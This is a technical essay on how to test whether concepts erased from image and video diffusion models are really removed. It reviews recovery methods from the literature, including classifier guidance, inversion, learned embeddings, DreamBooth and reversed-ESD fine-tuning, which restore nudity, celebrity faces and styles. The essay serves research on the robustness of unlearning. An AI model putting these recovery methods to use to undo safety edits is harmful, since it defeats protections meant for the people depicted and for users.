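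$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - g\,\sigma_t\, \nabla_{z_t} \text{BCE}\left(f(z_t, t),\, 1\right)$$

where BCE is the same classification loss as for a logistic-regression probe. Bayes' theorem shows what each part contributes:

$$\nabla_{z} \log p(z \mid \text{church}) = \nabla_{z} \log p(z) + \nabla_{z} \log p(\text{church} \mid z)$$

The classifier supplies the last term, which points towards churches, and the erased model supplies the term that keeps the picture plausible. If the edit changed only the model's response to the word and left pictures of churches plausible, guidance should find them. This directly tests for the avoidance that Lu and colleagues suspect in UCE and ESD-x. Their results, as the website Paper Notes summarises them, fit this expectation. The success rate was 45.6% for UCE and 47.8% for ESD-x, but 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for gradient ascent. With extra noise as well, the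 rate rose to 75.6% for UCE and 20.3% for STEREO.

The classifier has learned from labelled examples what churches look like, so strong enough guidance could impose a church-like pattern on any model's images. One control is to train a classifier for an object that the original model never learned, such as a mascot designed after its training data was collected, and use it to guide the unedited model. The success rate for the mascot measures how often guidance can produce an object without any stored knowledge of it in the model.

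### Starting noise that already contains the picture

Inversion runs the denoising process backwards to find starting noise that leads to a given picture. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) applied inversion to models with erased concepts and found starting noise that produces high-quality images of those concepts. They conclude that the information persists in the model.

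The existence of such a latent is weak evidence. With a deterministic sampler and very small steps, generation follows a differential equation $dz/dt = v_\theta(z, t)$. If the denoiser is smooth, the equation can run in either direction, so every picture has exactly one starting latent for any weights $\theta$, including random ones. The starting latent also has enough numbers to specify the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it has 16,384, as many as the finished latent that the decoder turns into pixels.

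It is more informative to ask whether the starting latent could plausibly have occurred by chance. The squared length of a random Gaussian latent of this size is about 16,384, with a standard deviation of only 181, so a latent far outside that range is not a normal seed. The full calculation of the picture's likelihood also accounts for how the model stretches or compresses space along the way:

$$\log p_\theta(z_0) = \log \mathcal{N}(z_T; 0, I) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot v_\theta(z_t, t)\, dt$$

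Rusanovsky and colleagues report that the likelihoods of their latents overlap with those of latents for pictures of other things. This rules out the explanation that only very strange noise can restore the concept. But noise can look statistically ordinary and still encode one particular picture, so the overlap does not show that the model contributed the concept.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes inverted latents, finds that erased concepts can reappear in over 90% of cases when the prompt is empty and the inversion has access to the erased model's weights. Its supplement reports that the rate is still above 50% for most object categories without that access. The empty prompt makes these high rates less surprising, since ESD and UCE aim their edits at the concept's name.

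The randomly initialised denoiser that *TINA+* describes is therefore an essential control. An erased model's score is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the random denoiser's score. However, this control corrects only for the information about the picture that the noise already contains. A model that had learned to draw everything except churches would probably still reconstruct a church better than a random network does, because it can draw walls, windows and sky.

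### A learned word for the concept

The experimenter can search for a new word instead of searching for noise. Textual inversion keeps the model frozen and adjusts one or a few input vectors for the text encoder until the model denoises a set of example pictures well. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, learned embeddings brought the object back in 71.2% of images for UCE and 65.9% for ESD-x. A single word vector has 768 numbers, far too few to store a set of pictures in detail. The vector also has to work with new seeds, so it can't succeed by encoding one image in the noise.

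Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, applied this idea to three video generators. They optimised the learned vectors on clips made by the unerased model, typically 20 clips for an object and 100 for nudity. Their loss combines the usual noise-prediction error with the distance between the predicted and the actual clean clip:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, v, t)\|_2^2\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat z_0(v, t) - z_0\|_2^2\right]$$

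The second term discourages vectors that reproduce only the surroundings, such as grass and a leash instead of a dog.

Two of the three erasure methods tested leave the weights unchanged. NegPrompt steers away from the concept with a negative prompt, and SAFREE changes activations during generation. The model certainly still holds the concept in both cases, so these results show how sensitive the test is. The third method, T2VUnlearning, fine-tunes the weights. The table gives detection rates for the generator CogVideoX-2B.

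| | Unerased | NegPrompt, before → after | SAFREE, before → after | T2VUnlearning, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, average | 56.2% | 25.0% → 35.0% | 14.5% → 19.5% | 7.4% → 10.3% |
| Nudity | 56.1% | 42.8% → 56.2% | 35.2% → 56.2% | 19.6% → 28.9% |

For nudity, the learned vectors bring NegPrompt and SAFREE back to the unerased level. For objects, they close only 32% of the gap for NegPrompt and 12% for SAFREE, even though both methods leave the original weights unchanged. The 6% they close for T2VUnlearning on objects is therefore poor evidence of removal, since the test would miss most of what a fully intact model can generate. The failure to restore Donald Trump's face on the larger CogVideoX-5B, which Xie and colleagues interpret as near-complete removal, is poor evidence for the same reason.

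Xie and colleagues also argue that any recovery must come from the frozen weights, because the test changes nothing else in the model. But textual inversion was invented to teach a generator new things, such as a particular toy that was never in its training data. The vectors carry information from the example clips, and the model combines features it already has to match those clips. This information can also transfer between models. In their tests, vectors learned on the T2VUnlearning model raised the nudity rate under NegPrompt from 42.8% to 60.0%, more than the vectors learned for NegPrompt itself. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that different methods leave similar traces, but it could also mean that the vectors encode nudity well enough for any related model to generate it.

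The new-mascot control would help here too. An experimenter would learn vectors for the mascot on the unedited model, using the same number of clips and vectors and the same training time as for the erased concept. If the mascot then appeared in 30% of videos, a 30% recovery rate for an erased object would be no evidence that the edited model had retained it.

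## Counting the steps and images needed to relearn the concept

With the weights fixed, it is hard to tell how much of a restored church image came from the injected vector, the starting noise or the learned word. A relearning test lets the weights change. Enough training can teach a generator almost any concept, so the useful measurement is how much training it needs.

Let $\theta_k$ be the erased model's weights after $k$ steps of fine-tuning on examples of the concept. Let $r(\theta)$ be the share of images in which a fixed detector finds the concept, using prompts and seeds set aside for testing. The relearning cost in steps, for a chosen detection rate $\rho$, is

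$$K(\rho) = \min\{k : r(\theta_k) \ge \rho\}$$

The cost in images is the smallest number $n$ of distinct training images that is enough within a fixed budget of $k_{\max}$ steps. Writing $\theta_k^{(n)}$ for the weights after $k$ steps on $n$ images,

$$N(\rho) = \min\{n : r(\theta_k^{(n)}) \ge \rho \ \text{ for some } k \le k_{\max}\}$$

One training run with regular checkpoints is enough to estimate $K$. Estimating $N$ requires a separate run for each value of $n$, preferably repeated with different images. If a run ends before the detection rate reaches $\rho$, the experimenter knows only that relearning takes more steps or images than the run used.

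A rate such as 50% doesn't suit every concept. When Liu and Zhang prompted the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 for cassette players, their classifier recognised a cassette player in only 6.75% of the images, so even the original model would not reach 50%. Setting $\rho$ as a share of the original model's rate, such as half, is safer.

### What the experimenter has to hold constant

Two relearning costs are comparable only if they come from the same procedure. The experimenter has to fix:

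- which weights may change
- the optimiser, learning rate and batch size
- the source of the training images
- the prompts used in training and testing
- the detector and the threshold $\rho$

Ren and colleagues show how much such choices matter. They taught their photograph-only generator the styles of 17 artists by training low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights. A separate network scored how closely the generated images matched each artist's paintings. They used the same model and paintings in every comparison. Adapters in the upsampling half of the U-Net scored 0.29 on average, compared with 0.26 for adapters throughout the U-Net. Adding a loss term that keeps images unchanged when the prompt doesn't mention the style had a much larger effect, raising the score from 0.14 to 0.29.

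The source of the training images matters because pictures generated by the original model show the concept as that model used to render it. Photographs or real paintings are a harder test and closer to what an outsider would have. Even unrelated pictures can sometimes revive an erased concept, so they are a useful extra condition.

The prompts determine which kind of relearning the test measures. Training on church pictures captioned "church" can succeed by reconnecting the word to an ability the model still has. DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator a particular subject from a few pictures, uses a rare token instead of a familiar name. The model may then draw churches when prompted with the new token but still not when prompted with "church".

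### Why steps and images give different answers

A run of $k$ steps with batch size $b$ trains the model on $kb$ pictures, counting repeats. Ren and colleagues trained each adapter for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 5 on about 22 paintings per artist, so each painting came up roughly 230 times. In a test from *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, described below, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained for 100 steps on single pictures from a set of 2,000, so the run used at most 100 of them. It had a tenth as many steps as Ren and colleagues' run but could include more than four times as many distinct pictures.

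The number of steps matters more to someone with plenty of images but a slow computer, while the number of images matters more to someone who has only five. Training for a long time on very few images may also make the model memorise them. It could then reproduce a training image, which the detector will count as a restored concept. To guard against this, the experimenter can test the model on new scenes and compare the results with the training images.

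### From relearn time to an area under a curve

The measure comes from research on image classifiers. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) retrained a classifier on the data it was supposed to have forgotten and counted the epochs (full passes through that data) until the loss fell to a fixed threshold.

Their definition of forgetting already includes the never-trained model. Let $D$ be the full training data, $D_r$ the part to keep, $w$ the trained weights and $S$ the procedure that makes the network forget. A readout $f$ is anything one can compute from the weights, such as the relearn time. Forgetting is complete for that readout if

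$$\text{KL}\Big(P\big(f(S(w)) \mid D\big)\ \Big\|\ P\big(f(S_0(w)) \mid D_r\big)\Big) = 0$$

for some procedure $S_0$ that makes no use of the forgotten data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. A network trained on other faces still "knows" that a forgotten face probably had two eyes, and the definition rightly ignores this, because the never-trained network knows it too.

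Golatkar and colleagues also prove that the divergence between two readouts can't exceed the divergence between the weights. If an unlearned network's weights have the same distribution as a retrained network's, the two networks' relearn times will match under any training procedure. The converse doesn't hold, so networks with equal relearn times under one procedure may still differ under another.

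*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* tested forgetting on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces. Raising the loss on the forgotten class gave 100% error on it, as did retraining without the class, but the network with the raised loss relearned the class very quickly. The paper's own methods, which add noise to the weights, led to slower relearning, closer to that of a network that had never seen the data. The noise also caused errors of 2% to 3% on the remaining CIFAR-10 training pictures, which the original network classified perfectly, so some of the delay could come from general damage. A follow-up, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), describes relearn time as a proxy for the information left in the weights.

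Researchers later adjusted both the threshold and the scale. According to a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *Machine Unlearning*, a network can regain most of its accuracy quickly and then take a long time to recover the rest. Waiting for the full original accuracy would make such a network look as if it had forgotten thoroughly. The survey describes a measure called the Anamnesis Index, which accepts any accuracy within a margin $\alpha$ of the original and divides by the retrained network's time:

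$$\text{AIN} = \frac{\text{relearn time of the unlearned network}}{\text{relearn time of the retrained network}}$$

A value near 1 indicates effective forgetting, and a much lower value suggests that some information remains. A value far above 1 can mean that the edit changed the network too much, and such a large change could draw attention to the forgotten data.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, replace the threshold with the whole curve. Let $\Phi(\theta_t)$ be the error on the forgotten data at time $t$ of relearning, and $\Phi(\theta^*)$ the lowest error that training eventually reaches. The relearning convergence delay is

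$$\text{RCD} = \int_0^{\infty} \left[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi(\theta^*)\right] dt \;\approx\; \sum_{t=0}^{K} \left[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi(\theta^*)\right]$$

This is the area between the error curve and its floor. It is large if the error starts high, falls slowly, or both.

Tran and Woo derive a bound on this area for simple cases. They assume that training reaches the same optimum from any starting point and that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. If the curvature of the loss always lies between $\mu$ and $\beta$, gradient descent with a step size of $1/\beta$ multiplies the excess loss by at most $1 - \mu/\beta$ per step. Adding up the steps gives

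$$\text{RCD} \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{\mu}{\beta}\right)^{t}\left(\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^*\right) = \frac{\beta}{\mu}\left(\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^*\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss before relearning and $\mathcal{L}^*$ its minimum. The terms shrink exponentially, so a finite sum is a good approximation. Tran and Woo also assume that the ratio of largest to smallest curvature falls steadily during training. They use this to argue that adding noise to the weights, which pushes the ratio back up, should delay relearning.

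A denoiser's loss is not convex, and its training can end at many different sets of weights. Even in the convex case, the formula gives only an upper limit, so raising it allows slower relearning but doesn't guarantee it. When Tran and Woo tested their additions on Stable Diffusion models with harmful content erased, the result contradicted the theory. They used the optimiser Adam because plain gradient descent can't train the model.

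| Erased model | Nudity score | RCD |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.413 | 538.0 |
| ESD with noise | 0.224 | 524.1 |
| ESD with noise and gradient ascent | 0.330 | 517.2 |
| SalUn | 0.500 | 530.4 |
| SalUn with noise | 0.272 | 525.4 |
| SalUn with noise and gradient ascent | 0.250 | 506.5 |

Adding noise to ESD nearly halved the nudity score, but the model relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo attribute this contradiction to the Adam optimizer. The relearning scores differ by less than 6%, and it is unclear whether that gap is large because the comparison includes neither the original model nor a never-trained one.

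Their aim of maximising the delay also differs from removing the concept. If a concept has been removed, the model should take as long to relearn it as a model never trained on it would take to learn it. A longer delay points to damage or active resistance.

Two models can also have the same area but relearn at different speeds. Suppose one model starts with an excess error of 1 and loses 10% of it per step, while another starts at 0.5 and loses 5%. Both have an RCD of 10, but the first takes 22 steps to get below 0.1 and the second takes 32, even though the second starts with less error. Publishing the detection rate at every checkpoint lets readers compute the area or apply any threshold.

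### Bringing back ten objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4

Liu and Zhang erased ten objects, such as churches, parachutes and French horns, with ESD and UCE, and then tried two ways of bringing each one back. Their DreamBooth test fine-tunes the denoiser on pictures of the object for 500 steps. Their other test turns ESD around. For a noisy latent $z_t$, with "a photo of a church" as $c$ and "a photo of a building" as the related prompt $c^*$, it trains the erased model towards

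$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c^*, t) + \gamma\left[\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, \varnothing, t)\right]$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The plus sign pushes the image towards churches, where ESD had a minus sign. This run takes about 200 steps and changes the denoiser's attention layers. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten.

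| | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

The original model scores 74.88%. Liu and Zhang's text gives 59.03% for reversed ESD on the UCE models, but their results for the ten objects average 48.80%, which matches the table.

How to interpret the reversed test depends on which model supplies the target. Liu and Zhang write the erased model as $\theta'$ and the target's model as $\theta$, which suggests the original, but elsewhere they describe the test as using signals within the erased model. The formula helps to decide between these readings. A model that has fully learned ESD's objective satisfies, approximately,

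$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, \varnothing, t) \approx -\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing, t)\right]$$

if its predictions for the empty prompt have hardly changed. Here $\theta^*$ is the original model, as in the ESD formula. With the erased model's bracket in the target, training would push images further away from churches. The recovery to 76.68% is hard to explain unless the original model supplied the target.

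In that case, the erased model is copying a teacher that can draw churches. 200 steps of this training are enough to undo ESD, which matters to anyone relying on the edit. The result is weaker evidence of how much the erased model had kept, because a never-trained model would also learn from the same teacher. UCE was harder to reverse this way, although it edits only key and value matrices, so the number of edited weights may be a poor guide to how hard a concept is to relearn.

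DreamBooth trains on pictures rather than a teacher's predictions, but the two tests also differ in learning rate and computing time. The reversed run used ten times DreamBooth's learning rate. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so 200 of the larger steps allow about four times as much total movement as 500 of the smaller ones. That alone could explain why DreamBooth restored fewer objects after ESD. The number of steps is also a poor guide to computing time. For the cassette player, the 200 reversed steps took 369 seconds on average, while the 500 DreamBooth steps took 245. Each reversed step needs three predictions just to form the target.

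Results for individual concepts varied widely around these averages. After UCE, DreamBooth raised recognition of chain saws from 0% to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77.25%. UCE had barely erased golf balls, yet DreamBooth fine-tuning on pictures of them lowered recognition from 68.5% to 15%. A low score after fine-tuning can therefore come from a poor training run as well as from thorough erasure.

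For five painters' styles, Liu and Zhang used CLIP to compare each image with a text description of the style. ESD lowered the average score from 0.219 to 0.093, and reversed ESD restored it to 0.217. DreamBooth raised the average to 0.666, with a score of 0.971 for Caravaggio. These DreamBooth scores are suspiciously high, since the original model's images score about 0.26 against their own captions in Li, Liu and colleagues' experiments. A score near 1 probably reflects something other than a closer match to Caravaggio's style.

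### A hundred steps of Van Gogh

A single score after 200 or 500 steps shows at most that the model relearned the concept within that many steps. Li, Liu and colleagues tracked the concept's return during training. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, froze each erased model and trained new low-rank adapters in the denoiser's attention layers for 100 steps. The six methods included SPM, which adds small adapters that suppress a concept, and the group's own CeFlune, which finds the few linear modules that respond most distinctively to a concept and fine-tunes only those.

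The original model generated the training pictures. Li, Liu and colleagues tested with prompts for which the original model had produced a recognisable Van Gogh on all five seeds. A classifier counted the style as present if Van Gogh was among its ten most likely artists, which is lenient enough to detect a partial return. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how much training was needed to reach a 50% detection rate.

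| Method | Images without the style, before | After 100 steps | Steps to 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 92.0% | 72.5% | more than 100 |
| CeFlune | 99.0% | 0% | 1 to 50 |
| ESD | 90.0% | 1.5% to 18.5% | 1 to 100 |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | 1.5% to 18.5% | 1 to 100 |
| SPM | 53.5% | 1.5% to 18.5% | 1 to 100 |
| UCE | 43.5% | 1.5% to 18.5% | 0 |

UCE needs no training to relearn the style because the style already appeared in 56.5% of its images beforehand. CeFlune had the best starting score, but after 50 steps only 6.5% of its images lacked the style. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that such quick restoration could be useful when the reasons for an erasure no longer apply.

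Only AdvUnlearn resisted relearning, possibly because it edits the text encoder, while the new adapters sit in the denoiser. Training therefore had to teach the denoiser to paint like Van Gogh from whatever vectors the altered encoder now produces for his name. Relearning takes more than 100 steps if only the denoiser may change, but none if the experimenter may restore the standard CLIP encoder.

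CeFlune shows that an edit can block many inputs without making the concept slow to relearn. Li, Liu and colleagues also attacked nine erasure methods with five techniques that search for a prompt, picture or starting latent while the weights stay fixed. Averaged over six concepts, these attacks succeeded least often against CeFlune, at 23.7%, compared with 30.1% for AdvUnlearn and 61.4% for UCE. Yet the Van Gogh style that CeFlune had erased returned completely within 100 steps.

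The experiment has no baseline generator trained without any Van Gogh. If such a generator also learned the style from 100 such pictures, the style's fast return would not be evidence that ESD or CeFlune had left it in place.

### A concept that stayed away

In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result. Their method, TRuST, fine-tunes only the cross-attention weights that most affect a concept, and searches for them again after every update because the set keeps changing. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned the erased model on nudity within a small fixed budget. The share of test images that a detector flagged rose from 0.274% to 0.379%.

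Mansi and colleagues rightly call this recovery negligible. It shows that relearning the concept takes more than one short round of fine-tuning. They did not repeat the procedure on another erased model, so this may have been too little fine-tuning to revive the concept even after ESD. If the same fine-tuning quickly brought nudity back in an ESD model as a positive control, TRuST's result would be strong evidence that the concept is harder to relearn after TRuST. They present the test as an extra check, since they designed TRuST mainly to withstand hostile prompts.

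### Fine-tuning also teaches new concepts

Developers created fine-tuning methods such as DreamBooth to teach generators things they had never seen, so a concept that returns in any of these tests may be one the model has learned anew. Liu and Zhang call this a potential paradox.

The objection is serious, as Ren and colleagues' photograph-only generator shows. After 1,000 training steps on a few paintings, it reproduced artists' styles about as well as Stable Diffusion 1.4 did with its own adapter, although only Stable Diffusion had been trained on huge amounts of art. By then, we can no longer tell from the results which model had prior knowledge.

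Photographs seem to provide much of what a model needs to imitate an artistic style. Ren and colleagues estimated which training images had contributed most to each generated picture. For a picture in the style of Matisse, the top five were all photographs.

Tests with less training did distinguish the two models. Ren and colleagues used textual inversion, which learns only a new word vector, on Van Gogh's paintings. It produced the style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed in the photograph-only model. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference image without any training, scored 0.47 for style on Stable Diffusion and 0.22 on the photograph-only model. Prior knowledge therefore makes a measurable difference when the model can learn little, and that difference shrinks with more training. The early part of a relearning curve should be the most informative, so frequent checkpoints would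 help there. Ren and colleagues give style scores only for finished adapters, so we don't know how many steps prior knowledge of art would save.

### Savings compared with a never-trained model

Dividing by the never-trained model's cost answers the objection directly. Define the savings as

$$S = 1 - \frac{K_{\text{erased}}}{K_{\text{never}}}$$

with both costs measured by the same procedure. This is 1 minus the Anamnesis Index. Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same idea in 1885 to study his own memory. He relearned lists of syllables that he could no longer recite and measured how much time he saved compared with learning them the first time.

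Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an erased model needs 40 steps before churches reappear. If a never-trained model needs 50 steps to learn them, the savings are $1 - 40/50 = 20\%$, and the erased model has only a small head start. If the never-trained model needs 400 steps, the savings are 90%, and the erased model still had most of what it takes to draw a church. The erased model needs 40 steps in both cases, so that number alone can't distinguish them. Savings of zero match the definition of removal, at least on this one test. Negative savings mean that the erased model learns churches more slowly than a model that never saw one.

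Small savings are also hard to measure. If the experimenter tests only every tenth step, an erased model recorded at 40 steps may have needed anywhere from 31 to 40, and a never-trained model recorded at 50 may have needed anywhere from 41 to 50. The savings then lie somewhere between 2% and 38%. If the never-trained model is recorded at 400 steps instead, they lie between 90% and 92%. Results also vary between runs with different seeds.

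Fine-tuning can ruin a model's other abilities. A model that ends up drawing churches for every prompt will reach the threshold quickly, regardless of how much of the concept remained after erasure. The experimenter should therefore set a minimum performance on other concepts and discard any run that falls below it.

An edit that damages a model can also slow down learning in general, which would hide retained knowledge. Teaching both models an unrelated new object makes it possible to correct for this. Suppose the erased model needs 40 steps to learn churches and the never-trained model needs 50, but the erased model needs 20 steps to learn an invented mascot and the never-trained model needs only 10. The erased model learns the mascot at half the speed, so its 40 steps for churches correspond to about 20 at normal speed. The corrected savings are $1 - 20/50 = 60\%$ instead of 20%. This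 assumes that the damage slows the learning of both concepts by the same factor.

For a large generator, there is usually no never-trained model to supply $K_{\text{never}}$. The new-mascot control can serve as a substitute. The experimenter teaches the original model several such new objects, with the same number of pictures and the same settings, and uses the average number of steps as a rough estimate of how quickly the model learns something new. Churches may be easier or harder to learn than a mascot, so the new objects should resemble the erased concept as closely as possible, for instance recently completed buildings with an unusual shape. The experimenter can also train two small generators, one with churches and one without, and run the full test on both. This gives an exact baseline for the small models, but the savings might differ at the scale of Stable Diffusion.

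## When fine-tuning on other images brings the concept back

Fine-tuning on pictures of churches measures how fast a model learns or relearns churches. Pictures of roses and lobsters can't teach a model what churches look like, so if fine-tuning on them brings churches back, their appearance must come largely from the model's own weights. This test therefore bears more directly on whether the model retained the concept. It also has a natural baseline, because a model that was never trained on a person's face will not learn it from portraits of other people, however long the training lasts.

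The argument weakens if the training images are related to the concept, because pictures of chapels and bell towers could teach a model much of what it needs to draw a church. Captions may also help churches return without supplying their appearance, since training on "a photo of a castle" may repair the model's response to "a photo of a" followed by any building. If the training images come from a generator that can draw churches, a picture of a village may also have a small church in the background.

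The test also cannot show that a concept has been erased. If the concept returns, it was probably still in the model, but an intact concept may not return under that particular training.

### A hundred faces after portraits of ten other people

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the edited models on other images of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on 250 images of ten other celebrities. After erasing cars, ships and birds, they trained on images of subjects such as trout, roses and lobsters. They also erased Iron Man and a group of unsafe themes (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm). In most runs they trained low-rank adapters for 1,000 steps, but for UCE they fine-tuned all the weights.

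Three of the methods are new here. SDD trains the model's prediction for the concept to match its prediction without a prompt. EraseDiff treats erasing and preserving as two nested optimisation problems. SHS, like SalUn, finds the weights that matter most to the concept and fine-tunes those. The table shows how often a detector found the erased concept before and after the later fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
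|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
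| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

ESD's result for celebrities is very hard to explain unless the model retained their faces. The detector had to identify the right person, so the model must have drawn nearly all of the 100 faces recognisably after training on ten other people. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not name the generator that made their training images, but even a generator that could draw all 100 celebrities is very unlikely to have put their faces into portraits of other people. The captions probably helped, since both training and testing used "A portrait of" followed by a name. Training may have repaired the general link between names and faces, allowing the model to draw the faces it had retained.

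Some of the other rises are weaker evidence because the erasure had barely worked. With SalUn, the model still drew the erased objects in 83.1% of images before any fine-tuning. The Iron Man figures come from only five test prompts.

Revival can also begin early in fine-tuning. In a separate run with MACE and ten erased celebrities, the detector recognised them in 12% of images after 20 steps. When Suriyakumar and colleagues erased more concepts at once, revival increased with ESD, but the other methods showed no such trend. Sometimes an erased object appeared when the prompt didn't ask for it, such as a car in response to "a photo of an airplane", but this happened for less than 1% of 2,000 prompts.

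UCE hardly changed. The later training did reach the weights that UCE edits, because the celebrities also stayed away when Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE is robust because it maps a name directly to something more general, such as "a celebrity". The algebra of a cross-attention matrix suggests a further reason. Training on captions with vectors $c_i$ changes the matrix by a sum of terms $e_i c_i^\top$, where $e_i$ depends on the errors for those captions. For the vector $c_f$ of an erased name, the output changes by

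$$\Delta W c_f = \sum_i e_i\,(c_i \cdot c_f)$$

UCE's formula preserves the outputs for other names, so fine-tuning on images of those people should produce only small errors, which contain no information about the missing face. The layers that could draw the face are unchanged, but this training can't find the signal they need. UCE's low recovery figures are therefore not evidence that the face was removed. Learned embeddings restored most objects after UCE without changing any weights.

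Concepts can return even in a model that takes no text. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted 300 training photographs one after another from such a model, a face generator. With the deletion method ReTrack, about half of the photographs that the model had initially forgotten were recoverable by the end, although the later updates never reused them. With another method, SISS, the share was 7.9%. Here too, the model probably retained information about the deleted photographs, because an individual photograph is much harder to learn from photographs of other people than a type of object is.

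### Why unrelated training can reach the erased concept

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}$ be the loss on the new images and $\mathcal{L}_c$ the noise-prediction loss on pictures of the concept. A small training step of size $\tau$ changes the latter by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_c \approx -\tau\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}} \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_c$$

If the gradients for roses and churches point partly in the same direction, training on roses also makes the model better at denoising churches. Two gradients over hundreds of millions of shared weights will rarely be exactly perpendicular.

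Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simplified denoiser that predicts noise by multiplying its input by one matrix $W$. The input is $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, a mixture of image and noise. The erased concept occupies a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$, with projection matrix $P_{\mathcal{C}}$, and erasure means $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$. If the fine-tuning gradients span the directions $\mathcal{S}$, their bound is

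$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t\|_F \ge 2\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)\,\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}})$$

They conclude that any overlap between $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ makes some revival inevitable. However, $\gamma$ measures the worst case, so it is zero if $\mathcal{S}$ contains even one direction perpendicular to $\mathcal{C}$, as it would with varied training images. The bound then doesn't guarantee any revival.

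With $\Sigma_t$ as the covariance of the input, the gradient is $2(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I)$. Its part in the erased directions is $-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}$, which is nonzero whatever the new images show. Fine-tuning therefore changes the weights in those directions, but this doesn't necessarily bring the concept back. If the new images have no content in $\mathcal{C}$, the input there is pure noise, and the denoiser learns to subtract all of it, so the finished picture has nothing in $\mathcal{C}$. A concept can return only if the network still stores it somewhere else, and a single matrix can't represent that case.

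A bound on the size of the update is more useful. Let $G$ be the gradient's part in $\mathcal{C}$ and $\lambda$ the largest variance of the new images in those directions. The best single step along $G$ then has a length of at least

$$\frac{\|G\|_F}{2\,(\alpha_t\lambda + 1 - \alpha_t)}$$

When the training images barely vary in the concept's directions, the loss is flat there and a small gradient can move the weights a long way. This may partly explain why harmless training sometimes has such a large effect.

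### From golf clubs to piano keyboards

Suriyakumar and colleagues chose other concepts of the same kind at random. In *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025), George, Dasaraju and colleagues instead ordered concepts by how closely they relate to the erased one. For golf balls, the ten concepts run from golf clubs, golf tees, driving ranges and miniature golf to yoga mats and piano keyboards. For Van Gogh, the list has Fauvism and Impressionism near the start and ends with Cubism and Surrealism. They fine-tuned the erased model on 50 images of each concept in turn, from near to distant, with eight passes over each set.

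George and colleagues generated the images with Stable Diffusion 3. Because that model can draw golf balls, they used negative prompts to keep the balls out and a classifier to discard any pictures that still contained one. This removes obvious contamination, but a classifier can miss a ball that is small or half hidden.

The revival point is the first checkpoint of this later fine-tuning at which a fixed detector finds the concept again. George and colleagues express it as the number of concepts trained on so far. They count a concept as revived only when the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, is within 0.02 of the original model's score and a classifier finds the concept in at least 30% of the test images.

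The double threshold prevents a slight rise in one measure from counting as revival, but it can also hide a clear return of the concept. *The Illusion of Unlearning* reports that fine-tuning raised nudity from 16% to 70% of images in the model erased with MACE, and from 0% to 61% in the one erased with Receler. Both count as "no revival" because their CLIP scores, which measure how well images match their prompts, stayed too low.

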